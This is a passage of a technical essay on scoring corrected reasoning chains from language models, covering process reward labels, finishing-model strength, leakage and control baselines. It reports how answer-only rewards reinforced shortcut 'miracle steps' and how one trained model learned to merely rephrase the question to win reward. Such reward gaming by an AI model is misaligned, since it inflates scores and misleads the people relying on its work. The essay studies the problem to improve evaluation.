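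The answer score is about 10 percentage points too high if a single false step makes a solution unsound, but less than one point too high if a solution only needs a valid argument supporting its answer. On these questions, the final answer was a good guide to whether a strong model could produce a convincing argument for it, but a much poorer guide to whether every line was true. The truth of each line matters if people will learn from the steps or reuse an intermediate result.

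The stricter standard is the natural choice for many correction tests. An evaluator who plants one false step and asks the model to remove it already treats a single false step as a failure, and should judge the corrected chain the same way. A test could reasonably use the looser standard, but it should then leave out planted errors that don't damage the argument.

The evidence for the low rate under the looser standard is thin. The rate depends on how the researchers classified 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of them. Annotators in a pilot study disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, which affects the largest group. The researchers had the reference answers when they prepared the labels, and they acknowledge that this could make subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct answers.

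Weaker models may also fail in more serious ways. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flaws in the reasoning that led their small model to right answers, and only 15 were errors that made no difference to the answer. The most common type, with 34 cases, was failing to check that an operation was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. There were also 22 numerical coincidences, 21 rules inferred from a few cases, 21 miracle steps and 18 unproven assumptions.

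The contrast is partly due to the two studies defining flaws differently. The physics study didn't count a plausible claim as an error just because the model failed to justify it, so a lucky but true assumption could pass. Mang and colleagues counted such gaps, but told their judge to ignore mistakes that the model corrected itself. Wang and colleagues let their readers overlook minor errors that don't affect the answer, yet their published examples of flawed solutions include the miscalculated sum whose whole-number part was still 3. False discovery rates are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same rules.

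### Rewarding right answers in training

Researchers often train models by rewarding right answers. For example, the reward for the critics described earlier depends on whether revised solutions reach the reference answer. A shortcut that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning, so training can reinforce the shortcut.

Mang and colleagues compared this kind of reward with one that takes the reasoning into account. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems. One copy received a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The other copy's reward came from a small scoring model, which marked the whole solution using a ten-point marking scheme, or *rubric*, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each problem. The rubrics gave credit for any valid method but required the solution to check necessary conditions, cover all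 cases and connect its steps.

The copy trained with rubrics did better on all four test sets. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it found at least one right answer for about 84% of problems, compared with 58% for the copy trained on answers. When the reasoning also had to pass Gemini's check, the figures fell to 62.6% and 26.7%.

The types of flaw changed as well:

| Flaw behind a right answer | Trained on answers | Trained with rubrics |
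|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Harmless errors probably became more common because the rubric-trained copy wrote longer solutions, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. On the reflection problem, it worked out that two rounds return a point to its starting place and correctly concluded that the point started at (−7, −1). It then added an unnecessary check, in which it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The copy trained on answers had reached the same result by undoing the wrong number of rounds. Both solutions fail under a rule that allows no false steps, although only the first contains a complete argument.

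The size of the improvement is uncertain, partly because Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the examples used to train the scoring model, and judged the final solutions. Human readers accepted 93 of the 388 solutions that Gemini flagged as unsound, though it was about equally strict with both copies. The counts in the table leave out solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they miss flaws that the rubrics couldn't detect. The comparison is also between two trained copies, so it doesn't show whether rewarding answers made miracle steps more common than before training.

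The difference was smaller in the human readings. Readers found unsound reasoning behind 152 of 403 right answers (38%) from the copy trained on answers and 153 of 457 (33%) from the copy trained with rubrics. This gap could be due to chance. The two copies gave almost the same number of right answers with unsound reasoning, but the copy trained with rubrics gave more with sound reasoning (304, compared with 251).

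## When a sound correction is marked wrong, and how strong the finishing model should be

The answer score can also be too low, because a sound corrected chain doesn't always lead to the reference answer. The finishing model may make a mistake, the program that extracts its answer may misread it, or the reference answer may be wrong. All of these lower the sensitivity, s. A stronger finishing model makes fewer mistakes but also repairs more of the errors that the corrector missed, so choosing how strong it should be involves a tradeoff.

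### Where sound corrections lose credit

In the midpoint problem, a finishing model that receives h = −3 and k = 3 could multiply them and write 9 instead of −9. A single multiplication rarely goes wrong, but the risk grows with the number of steps left. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete five steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but twenty steps only about 67% of the time.

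Some of these failures are just bad luck. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* reports an experiment that sampled new continuations from the last valid part of a failed solution. In some cases at least one continuation reached the right answer, while in others they all failed. Running the finishing model more than once should therefore recover some sound chains, but not those the model is unable to finish correctly.

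A chain can also be sound but too terse for the finishing model to follow. If a corrector writes "the other case follows by symmetry", a weak model may not be able to fill in the argument, though a strong one can. Models also sometimes reject good reasoning. When Li and Goyal had models continue from part of another model's reasoning, the models often failed to recognise that it was correct. Some of these passages already contained the right answer, but the models rejected it and followed an incorrect line of reasoning.

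Extraction failures can be common with small models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had small models finish the reasoning of larger ones. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, Phi-3-Mini needed a second prompt for its answer in 28.6% of cases. In 14.8% of cases, the program still couldn't extract an answer. An evaluator who counts those cases as wrong can't get a sensitivity much above 85%, however good the corrected chains are. On MATH problems, the second prompt reduced the failures from 14.0% to 0.04%.

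The reference answer may be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with incorrect or unphysical reference answers. It kept 79 of the 99 questions and corrected the answers to 14 of those. With the original answers, a sound solution to any of those 14 would normally have counted as wrong. If sound solutions were equally common on every question, even a perfect finishing model would have had a sensitivity of 65/79, or about 82%.

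They dropped some other questions because more than one answer was defensible. One involved Basquin's law, which engineers use to estimate how many loading cycles a material can survive. The solver had to assume a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer used 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard.

Wrong reference answers are probably much rarer in school-level problems, but even a low rate can matter in a correction test because of how evaluators collect flawed chains. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong and that a model solves 90% of the problems correctly. It will make real mistakes on about 98 of the other 980 problems, and nearly all its answers to the 20 will also fail to match the reference answers. An evaluator who keeps every solution marked wrong then has about 118 chains, 17% of them from problems with a faulty reference answer. About 18 of those 20 chains are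 correct, so a corrector that correctly leaves them unchanged gets no credit. Singh and colleagues reduced this risk by asking volunteers to confirm that the reasoning contained a mistake.

If the corrector fixes the original error but then makes a new one and reaches a wrong answer, a score meant to measure soundness should reject the chain. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the corrector can repair the original error would want to credit the repair.

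Sound chains can get credit much more often than repaired chains do. Suppose that 70 of 100 corrected chains are repaired, of which 55 are sound and 15 contain a new mistake. The finishing model reaches the reference answer from 52 of the sound chains and 3 of the chains with a new mistake. Its sensitivity to soundness is 52/55, or 95%, but only 52 + 3 = 55 of the 70 repaired chains, or 79%, get credit.

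### Monte Carlo step labels

There is little direct evidence on how often finishing models fail on sound corrected chains. The closest well-studied case is a method of labelling individual steps to train *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. Training them takes many labelled steps, and human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used a cheaper method called Monte Carlo estimation, which calculates with random samples.

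The method takes a solution up to a given step, has a model finish it K times with some randomness, and compares each final answer with the reference answer. Researchers call this model the completer, but it does the same job as a finishing model. They turn the results into a label in one of two ways:

soft label = (1/K) · Σ 1(aₖ = a\*)

hard label = maxₖ 1(aₖ = a\*)

Here aₖ is the answer from continuation k, a\* is the reference answer, and 1(·) equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. If three of eight continuations reach it, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

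As Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, both labels estimate a particular model's chance of future success, whereas correctness is a fixed property of a step. In the midpoint problem, a weak model that always follows the wrong step h = 6 will answer 18 every time, so both labels are 0. A strong model that corrects the error half the time will give a soft label of about 0.5 and almost certainly a hard label of 1. A correct step in a difficult problem can also get 0, if the model can't solve the rest.

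Hard labels are also more likely to be positive as K grows. If a model succeeds from a given point with probability p, the chance that at least one of K continuations succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table assumes p is 0.6 for every sound chain and 0.1 for every unsound one.

| Continuations, K | Sound chains credited | Unsound chains credited | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 50.0 |
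| 3 | 93.6% | 27.1% | 66.5 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 57.0% | 43.0 |

The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator runs the finishing model several times and accepts a correction if any run reaches the right answer. With these numbers, three runs separate sound from unsound chains better than one run does, but eight runs separate them less well than one.

### How often the labels are wrong

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) checked Monte Carlo labels against the 3,400 human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench. They ran eight continuations from each step and placed the error at the first step from which none succeeded. The share of noisy labels was 56.2% with Llama 3.1 8B and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

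Whether the labels put the error too early or too late depended on how often the model could solve the problem unaided. On problems it rarely solved, the labels tended to be too early, because the model failed even when it started from correct steps. These early labels are the equivalent of missed credit for a sound correction. Qwen, the stronger model, produced late labels mostly on problems it usually solved, because it could repair an error and still reach the right answer. Llama's late labels were spread more evenly across easy and hard problems.

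A larger model doesn't necessarily give better labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with human labels. The models' labels were between 61.0% and 66.5% accurate. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained in mathematics reached 66.5%.

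Earlier work favoured larger models. *Math-Shepherd* reported that larger models gave better labels, and that hard labels for GSM8K were 86% accurate with a 70-billion-parameter model and four continuations. *Athena* (2025) reported 78.2% accuracy with Mistral 7B and 83.4% with Qwen2.5-72B, based on 50 questions. These results may be compatible. Making a weak model stronger helps it finish more sound chains, but once it can finish most of them, extra strength mainly lets it repair unsound ones.

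Xie, Xu and colleagues tried to filter out repairs by having a judge model read each successful continuation. The judge rejected a continuation as evidence that a step was correct if it explicitly corrected that step. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, label accuracy rose to between 66.9% and 71.0%. The judge can only catch corrections that appear in the text, so unstated ones probably account for some of the remaining errors.

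In their examples, a process reward model trained on the original labels scored some correct steps too low and some wrong steps too high. In a base-3 subtraction problem, it gave only 40.3 out of 100 to a correct step that converts 212₃ to 23. In a problem about the prime factors of 10,101, it gave 88.9 to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 = 13 × 37.

Zhang and colleagues assessed the labels indirectly by training process reward models on labels from different sources and testing the models on ProcessBench. The average F1 score was 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels, 46.5 with a judge's labels for the same solutions, and 56.5 with a smaller set of human labels. The next table gives the percentage of fully correct solutions that each trained model accepted.

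| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 91.2 | 71.9 | 41.3 | 54.4 |
| Judge | 99.0 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.4 |
| People | 95.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 |

The model trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted most sound solutions to grade-school problems but rejected more than half of those in OlympiadBench. We would expect this if the labels had penalised correct steps in hard problems, but the method doesn't always produce this result. Another model, trained on the older *Math-Shepherd* labels, accepted at least 93.8% of the sound solutions in every set, though it located only 4.0% of the errors in Omni-MATH.

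### Adjusting for difficulty

Researchers disagree about how many successes should count as evidence that a step is correct. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one success in eight to seven in eight and got the best results by accepting a step after a single success. *SCOPE* (2025) also found a small advantage for hard labels and noted that correct steps in complex problems can get low soft labels because the final answer is hard to reach.

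Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, found that accepting any success let too many wrong steps through. They instead compare the success rate after a step with the success rate from the bare question. In simplified form,

contribution = success rate after the step ÷ success rate with no steps,

and they accept the step if the result is above 0.5. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 20% of the time unaided and 18% of the time after a certain step. A soft label of 0.18 looks bad, but the contribution is 0.9, which suggests that the step did little harm. Ding and colleagues make a similar adjustment, dividing the soft label by the unaided success rate and capping the result at 1.

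This is fairer to correct steps in hard problems, but it still gives credit to wrong steps that the model repairs. If a model solves an easy problem 95% of the time whatever the chain contains, a wrong step also gets a contribution of 1.

### Weaker models finishing stronger models' reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues studied whole chains of reasoning, and deliberately used weak models to finish them. They collected 84,396 chains from 12 open-weight models, which had answered questions from MATH, GPQA and the LSAT. They cut chains with right answers after every third sentence and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continue from each cut. Their main measure, *first-order transfer utility*, is the average success rate:

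U(T) = (1/|X|) · Σ μ_T(x), summed over x in X.

T is the model that wrote the chains, and X is the set of positions 2%, 4%, and so on up to 100% of the way through a chain. μ_T(x) is the share of answers the small models get right after reading the first x% of a chain. A high value means the chains help throughout, not just when the answer appears at the end.

More accurate models tended to write less helpful chains. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings and 0 means no relationship. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but came eleventh out of twelve for utility. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate models and came first for utility, although it dropped to sixth on MATH when the researchers left out openings that already contained the answer. The published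 95% interval for the correlation, −0.42 to −0.36, covers variation between chains but not between models. The general relationship is much less certain than this interval implies, because the study included only twelve models.

Longer chains were more useful to the small models, with a correlation of 0.68, but controlling for length barely changed the relationship between usefulness and accuracy. If corrections follow the same pattern, a weak finishing model could give some of the best correctors low scores because they leave out steps.

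The rankings were similar whether Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B did the finishing, with a correlation that averaged about 0.90 across the three sets of questions. The researchers also tried stronger models on 151 MATH problems. In the table, the unaided advantage is how much more accurate each model was on its own than the two small models were on average.

| Finishing model | Unaided advantage (points) | Lowest and highest utility | Correlation with Phi-3-Mini's ranking |
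|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | n/a | 0.49–0.75 | n/a |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.9 | 0.71–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.1 | 0.62–0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.8 | 0.83–0.98 | 0.74 |

The strongest model on these problems, Qwen3-4B, also had the narrowest range of scores, which would be expected if stronger finishing models reduce the differences between chains. Models also seem to continue chains from related models more easily. With Qwen2.5-14B as the finishing model, the four models built on Qwen ranked an average of two places higher on MATH than they did with Phi-3-Mini.

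These stable rankings are reassuring about sensitivity, but they come only from chains with right answers, so they are weak evidence about answer scores as a whole. A set of corrected chains also contains unsound ones, and the finishing models may differ more in how they handle those.

Roytburg and colleagues tested wrong chains separately. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini, the more capable of the two small models, averaged 0.530 on chains with right answers and 0.185 on chains with wrong ones. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.361 and 0.068. The stronger model did better on both kinds of chain, and its gap between the two was larger, at 0.345 against 0.293. These figures aren't estimates of s and f, because most of the chains were incomplete and the researchers sorted them by final answer, not soundness. The wrong chains also probably came from harder problems.

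Models whose right chains were more helpful also tended to have wrong chains from which the small models could still reach the right answer. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 to 0.81. A corrector that explains its steps fully may therefore get more credit for both its sound and unsound chains.

### Choosing the strength

A stronger finishing model generally raises both s and f, so the aim should be a large gap between them. A very weak model fails whether or not the chain is sound, and a very strong one succeeds either way. The best choice is usually a model between these extremes that can rarely solve the problem alone but can finish it from a sound chain.

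In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), researchers trained a model using rewards based on a second model's chance of finishing the solution. When the second model was strong, the trained model ended up only rephrasing the question. A strong model can solve the problem as easily from a rephrased question as from real progress, so its success doesn't show that the reasoning it was given was useful. The researchers expected a very weak second model to cause problems too.

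The right strength depends on the problem. A current frontier model would be too strong for the midpoint problem. A small model might work well there but fail on an olympiad problem even when given a sound chain. Ding and colleagues suggest matching the model to the difficulty, using the model's unaided success rate as a guide. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty may therefore need different finishing models for different groups of problems, with the same model used for every corrector on a given problem.

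Using a weaker finishing model also tests how readable the chain is. This is useful if people or weaker models will need to check the steps, since a sound but cryptic correction helps them less. In a separate test on MATH, Phi-3-Mini was better at telling correct chains from incorrect ones when the chains came from models with higher transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues found no reliable benefit on GPQA, where checking depends more on scientific knowledge. But if the evaluator only wants to know whether the corrector can reason soundly, penalizing terse writing makes the score less accurate.

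### Using several finishing models

Averaging the scores from several finishing models makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one model. Sun and colleagues averaged results from a Llama model and a Qwen model for this reason. But this also averages the gap between s and f, so adding a poor finishing model can make the score less informative.

Another option is to keep only the cases where a weak and a strong model agree. In *Athena*, this raised the accuracy of step labels to 94.1%. Zhang and colleagues also kept only solutions for which Monte Carlo labels and a judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of their data. Discarding the rest is reasonable when building a training set, but it can badly distort an answer score.

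The next table shows why, using the invented strong model (s = 0.98, f = 0.70) and weak model (s = 0.80, f = 0.15) from earlier. It assumes that 400 of 1,000 corrected chains are sound and that the two models succeed or fail independently.

| Reaches the reference answer | Sound chains | Unsound chains |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 314 | 63 |
| Strong model only | 78 | 357 |
| Weak model only | 6 | 27 |
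| Neither model | 2 | 153 |

The two models agree on 532 chains, and treating a right answer as a sign of soundness correctly classifies 467 of them, or 88%. But both models reach the right answer on 377 of the 532, so the answer score is 71%, while only 40% of all the chains are sound. Dropping the chains on which the models disagree removes most of the unsound chains and relatively few of the sound ones.

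Disagreements between the strong and weak models are worth keeping because they help show where the answer score is unreliable. Of the 435 chains from which only the strong model succeeds, 357 (82%) are unsound. The other 78 are sound, but the weak model couldn't finish them. People who can check only a limited number of chains could start with these 435. Real models won't separate the chains this neatly, because a terse step or a well-hidden error can make both fail.

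## Control conditions that isolate what the correction contributed

Even a well-chosen finishing model gets some answers right for reasons unrelated to the correction. An evaluator can estimate how many by running the same model on the same problems with different material to read. The table gives invented results.

| What the finishing model reads besides the problem | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
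| The flawed chain | 55% |
| The flawed chain, reworded but not corrected | 57% |
| The corrected chain | 80% |
| The corrected chain with its answer removed | 74% |

The finishing model scores 25 points higher with the corrected chain than with the flawed one, but only 10 points higher than with no chain. The flawed chain misleads the model and lowers its score by 15 points, so a corrector that returned an empty chain would gain 15 of the 25 points. The 25-point gain is the relevant one if the finishing model has to work from some version of the chain, and the 10-point gain is relevant if it could solve the problem without one.

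The 55% is also the answer score of a corrector that returns every chain unchanged. All of those chains are unsound, so 55% is that corrector's false-positive rate, f. A real corrector may have a different false-positive rate.

The reworded chain tests whether new wording helps by itself. It might, because typing errors and paraphrases changed how often models recovered in the experiments described earlier. Here, new wording accounts for only 2 of the 25 points. The corrector can do the rewording, which keeps the style similar, but someone has to check that the error is still there, because a model asked to paraphrase "h = 6" might write "h = −3" without mentioning the change.

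Research on critiques uses similar placebos. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model continues failed solutions with a critique, without one, and with a generic hint. *ToolRM* (2025) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. It trained a critic to comment on another model's calls to software tools. Revisions based on the trained critic's comments were 11.4 points more accurate than results without a critic. Most of that gain came from having any critique at all, since revisions based on the same critic's comments before training were only 2.0 points less accurate.

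The score is 70% with no chain, 80% with the corrected chain, and 74% with the corrected chain minus its answer. So 6 of the 10 points gained from the corrected chain depend on the stated answer, and the other 4 depend on the rest of the text.

These differences are net figures. On 100 problems, a gain of 10 correct answers could mean that the corrected chain helped on 10 and hurt on none, or helped on 25 and hurt on 15. Because every condition uses the same problems, the evaluator can count how many the chain helped on and how many it hurt on.

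None of the five conditions shows whether the corrector repaired the flawed chain or wrote a new solution. To find out, the evaluator can have the corrector solve each problem without seeing the flawed chain, then give that solution to the finishing model. If the result is again 80%, the correction test has measured ordinary problem solving.

RealCritic, the critique benchmark described earlier, allows a similar comparison because each model both corrects solutions and answers the questions directly. When GPT-4o corrected other models' solutions, it scored 5.1 points above the 50% baseline that Tang and colleagues used, but 3.5 points below its own score from answering directly. Four of the six models, including GPT-4o, scored lower when correcting than when answering directly.

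### When there is little left to gain

If the finishing model solves 98% of the problems unaided, a correction can raise its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points over giving it no chain. On 200 problems that is four more right answers, which is too few to distinguish good correctors from lucky ones. A difference near zero may therefore mean that the corrections were useless or that the model didn't need them.

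*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) requires this check before experiments that corrupt chains of thought. Unless a model does clearly better with an intact chain than with the question alone, its success after corruption is little evidence of whether it uses the chain. For one set of 60 problems, Garcia kept only those that models solved less than half the time from the question alone. On these, corrupting the first third of the chain lowered accuracy by 77 points.

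An evaluator can select hard problems in the same way, but should measure the baseline again afterwards. Suppose the finishing model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and the evaluator keeps the 50 or so it fails on the first run. On a second run, the model will solve about half of those without any chain. An evaluator who assumed a baseline of zero would credit the corrector with these successes.

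### From explanations to corrections

The comparison with and without a chain comes from research on written explanations. That research asks whether a model's explanation helps an observer to predict the model's output, a property called *simulatability*. The observer can be a person or another model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, write the measure as

Acc(qr → a) − Acc(q → a),

where q is the question, r is the explanation and a is the answer to predict. In other words, it is accuracy with the problem and explanation minus accuracy with the problem alone. In a correction test, r is the corrected chain and a is the reference answer. In simulatability research, a is usually whatever the model answered, right or wrong. The measure remains in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which trains one observer with explanations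 and another without.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, noted that an observer can succeed without learning anything from an explanation, either by guessing from the question or by reading the answer in the explanation. Subtracting the question-only accuracy deals with guessing. To deal with leakage, they hid the question and had the observer predict the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeded, they classed the explanation as leaking. They then averaged the gain within each group and gave the two groups equal weight:

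LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

LAS₀ is the average gain from explanations that don't leak the answer, and LAS₁ is the average gain from those that do. Weighting the two equally matters because leaking is so common. By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in one dataset and 97% in another leaked the answer.

The measure was negative for some models. One scored −15.8 points on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and −7.1 on commonsense questions. The observer still predicted 93.7% of that model's SNLI outputs when given its explanations, so the problem wasn't visible in the raw accuracy. Hase and colleagues traced the negative scores to the explanations that didn't leak, which tended to mislead the observer. The model wrote its explanations without conditioning them on its answers, so the two could easily disagree.

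A human explanation in the same research shows how this happens. The question was when people buy more products, and the answer was "economic boom". The explanation was "being able to use", which was one of the wrong options. The observer predicted the correct answer without the explanation and an incorrect one with it.

The size of a negative leakage-adjusted score partly reflects the equal weight it gives to leaking and non-leaking cases. Suppose explanations add 2 points in the 90% of cases that leak and subtract 30 points in the other 10%. The ordinary average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2 points, while the leakage-adjusted score is (2 − 30)/2 = −14. Misleading explanations also tend to fall in the non-leaking group, because it consists of cases in which the observer guessed wrong from the explanation alone.

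This leak test doesn't transfer well to mathematics. A reader should be able to get the answer from a complete, sound derivation without seeing the problem, so the test would count many of the best corrections as leaks. It makes more sense to group corrected chains by whether they state the answer.

Discarding every chain that leaks the answer would also be too strict, because a chain can leak the answer and still be useful. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, classified 1,221 human explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Only 141 supplied useful background knowledge, and 82 of those also gave away the answer.

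### Separating new information from leaked answers

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with a vacuous one that only turns the question and answer into a statement. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous explanation says that they can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. The score is

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y).

Here y is the answer, r is the explanation and b is the vacuous version. The trained model g gives the probability of y from r and b together, and g′ gives it from b alone. If the explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is log 1.6, about 0.47. An explanation that adds nothing scores zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero. An explanation of a wrong answer can still score above zero if it supports that answer, so correctness has to be checked separately.

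The difficulty is that the vacuous version already contains the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out that g′ may then be almost certain of the answer, which leaves the explanation nothing to add. Their own method tries to make the observer ignore leaked answers:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to follow much reasoning, the words it relies on are probably leaks.
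2. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, and leaves most of the explanation as it was.
3. The observer trains on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on anything that changes between them.

The score is the log probability this observer gives the right answer, minus the log probability given by a model that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation says that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers also tested this explanation with "The answer is True" added, the question restated as a fact, and the answer by itself. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the measures use different scales.

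| Measure | Human explanation | With answer added | Question restated as fact | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

By the ordinary accuracy difference, the bare answer scored almost three times as high as the real explanation. LAS was undefined when every explanation leaked the answer, because the non-leaking group had no members. Only RORA scored the human explanation well above the two empty ones and barely changed when the researchers added the answer.

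RORA would probably be harder to use on corrected chains. It finds leaks by averaging each word's influence over the whole dataset, which works for words like "True" that recur in many explanations, but in mathematics the leaked answer usually differs from problem to problem. Searching each chain for its reference answer is simpler, though that number can also be a legitimate intermediate result.

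As observers improve, they need explanations less. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a normalised gain that is meant to remain informative for stronger models. The simplest way to normalise is to divide the gain by the largest possible gain, which gives 10/30, or 33%, in the opening example. But this score can fall even if the explanations are no worse. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), after a model was trained to follow its own stated rules, an observer who never saw the rules predicted its behaviour 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%, which lowered the normalised score. Something similar could happen when the corrector is also the finishing model, since training may improve its unaided problem solving as well as its corrections.

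### Removing the answer from the chain

Small finishing models can depend almost entirely on a stated answer. Garcia took solutions to 300 GSM8K problems, corrupted the last third of each, and gave them to Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with an answer line, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line and kept the rest of the reasoning.

In a second test, Garcia put a wrong answer at the end of correct reasoning. Models with about 7 billion parameters then scored at or near zero. Phi-4, with 14 billion, followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed it about 1% of the time. An evaluator could use this test to screen finishing models, because a model that repeats the wrong answer isn't using the reasoning steps.

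The effect of removing an answer also depends on whether the finishing model may reason further. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave weaker models increasingly long openings of stronger models' reasoning chains. On AIME problems, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the chain stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. Removing the answer and requiring an immediate reply would therefore cause many sound chains to fail. Allowing more reasoning avoids this, but the finishing model then does some of the work being scored.

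Deleting the final answer may not be enough if the rest of the chain contains parts of it. In logic puzzles with several values to fill in, models that had to answer immediately had already been given 82.8% of the correct values, on average, when they first succeeded. The midpoint chain has the same problem, because once it states h = −3 and k = 3, only a multiplication remains.

Some researchers try to keep the model from leaking the answer as it writes. Tang and colleagues' prompt for RefCritic critiques includes the instruction "Do not expose any answer!" A corrector could likewise stop before the last step. Other researchers deal with leakage during scoring. Roytburg and colleagues, for example, left out openings that contained the answer.

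Even a chain of thought that doesn't state the answer can help for reasons that have little to do with its logic. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave a model fixed chains of thought for multiple-choice questions and rearranged the text in various ways.

| What the model read with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% |
| Full chain | 84.2% |
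| Chain with its sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Chain in random blocks of three words | 78.3% |
| Chain with all its words in random order | 69.6% |

The chain's words in jumbled order kept 19.7 of the 34.3 points that the full chain had added. Wang and Wei ruled out several simple explanations. Removing sentences that declared the answer made little or no difference in the setting where they tested it, and Wikipedia passages on the same topics added almost nothing. The chain's words clearly carried useful information, but the model hardly needed the steps in a logical order to benefit. A corrected chain can therefore beat the problem-alone baseline without containing a valid argument. Shuffling its sentences is an easy extra control. If the score barely changes, the finishing model probably isn't following the argument step by step.

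### Hiding the problem

Hiding the problem makes it harder for the finishing model to solve it from scratch, but the chain of reasoning may contain enough information to reconstruct it, as in the duck example.

Research on explanations shows that hiding information can replace one shortcut with another. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a text classifier would label new examples. On several datasets, the language models matched more than 70% of the classifier's labels when they knew only the task and the category names, and explanations added little. Replacing the names with labels such as "Class 1" stops the language models from relying on what they already know, but a dummy explanation that revealed which category each label stood for then scored higher than every real explanation method.

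Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy as a baseline. For corrections, the dummy could be a "chain" that restates the problem without any reasoning. If the finishing model does well with this chain while the original problem is hidden, hiding the problem hasn't stopped the model from solving it on its own. Without this check, correctors that begin by restating the problem would have an unfair advantage.

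### Changing the problem

A corrected chain that reaches the right answer by luck will often fail if the numbers in the problem change. *ReasonAgain* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests models this way. GPT-4o turned each problem into a short program with the numbers as inputs, and the researchers kept the programs that reproduced the known answer. They made five new versions of each problem and ran the program to get the new answers.

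GPT-4o's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 93.7% to 75.7% on GSM8K and from 84.3% to 50.8% on MATH. It solved all five new versions of only 59% of the GSM8K problems and 34% of the MATH problems it had originally solved. Some of this drop comes from the test. People who checked 100 cases from each set found errors in 8 from GSM8K and 17 from MATH, such as negative values for quantities that had to be positive. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

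A second comparison helps identify memorised answers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changes one number in some versions of a question and only the wording in others. A model that has memorised the original answer may give it for both kinds of version, even though it is wrong when the number has changed.

The evaluator can apply this to a correction by giving the finishing model the corrected chain as a worked example and asking it to solve a version with new numbers. Copying the old answer no longer works, and a method that gave the right answer by coincidence often fails too. The earlier chain reached the right answer for 15% of 80 by writing 80 × 0.2 = 12. If the number changes to 60, following that method correctly gives 60 × 0.2 = 12, but the right answer is 9.

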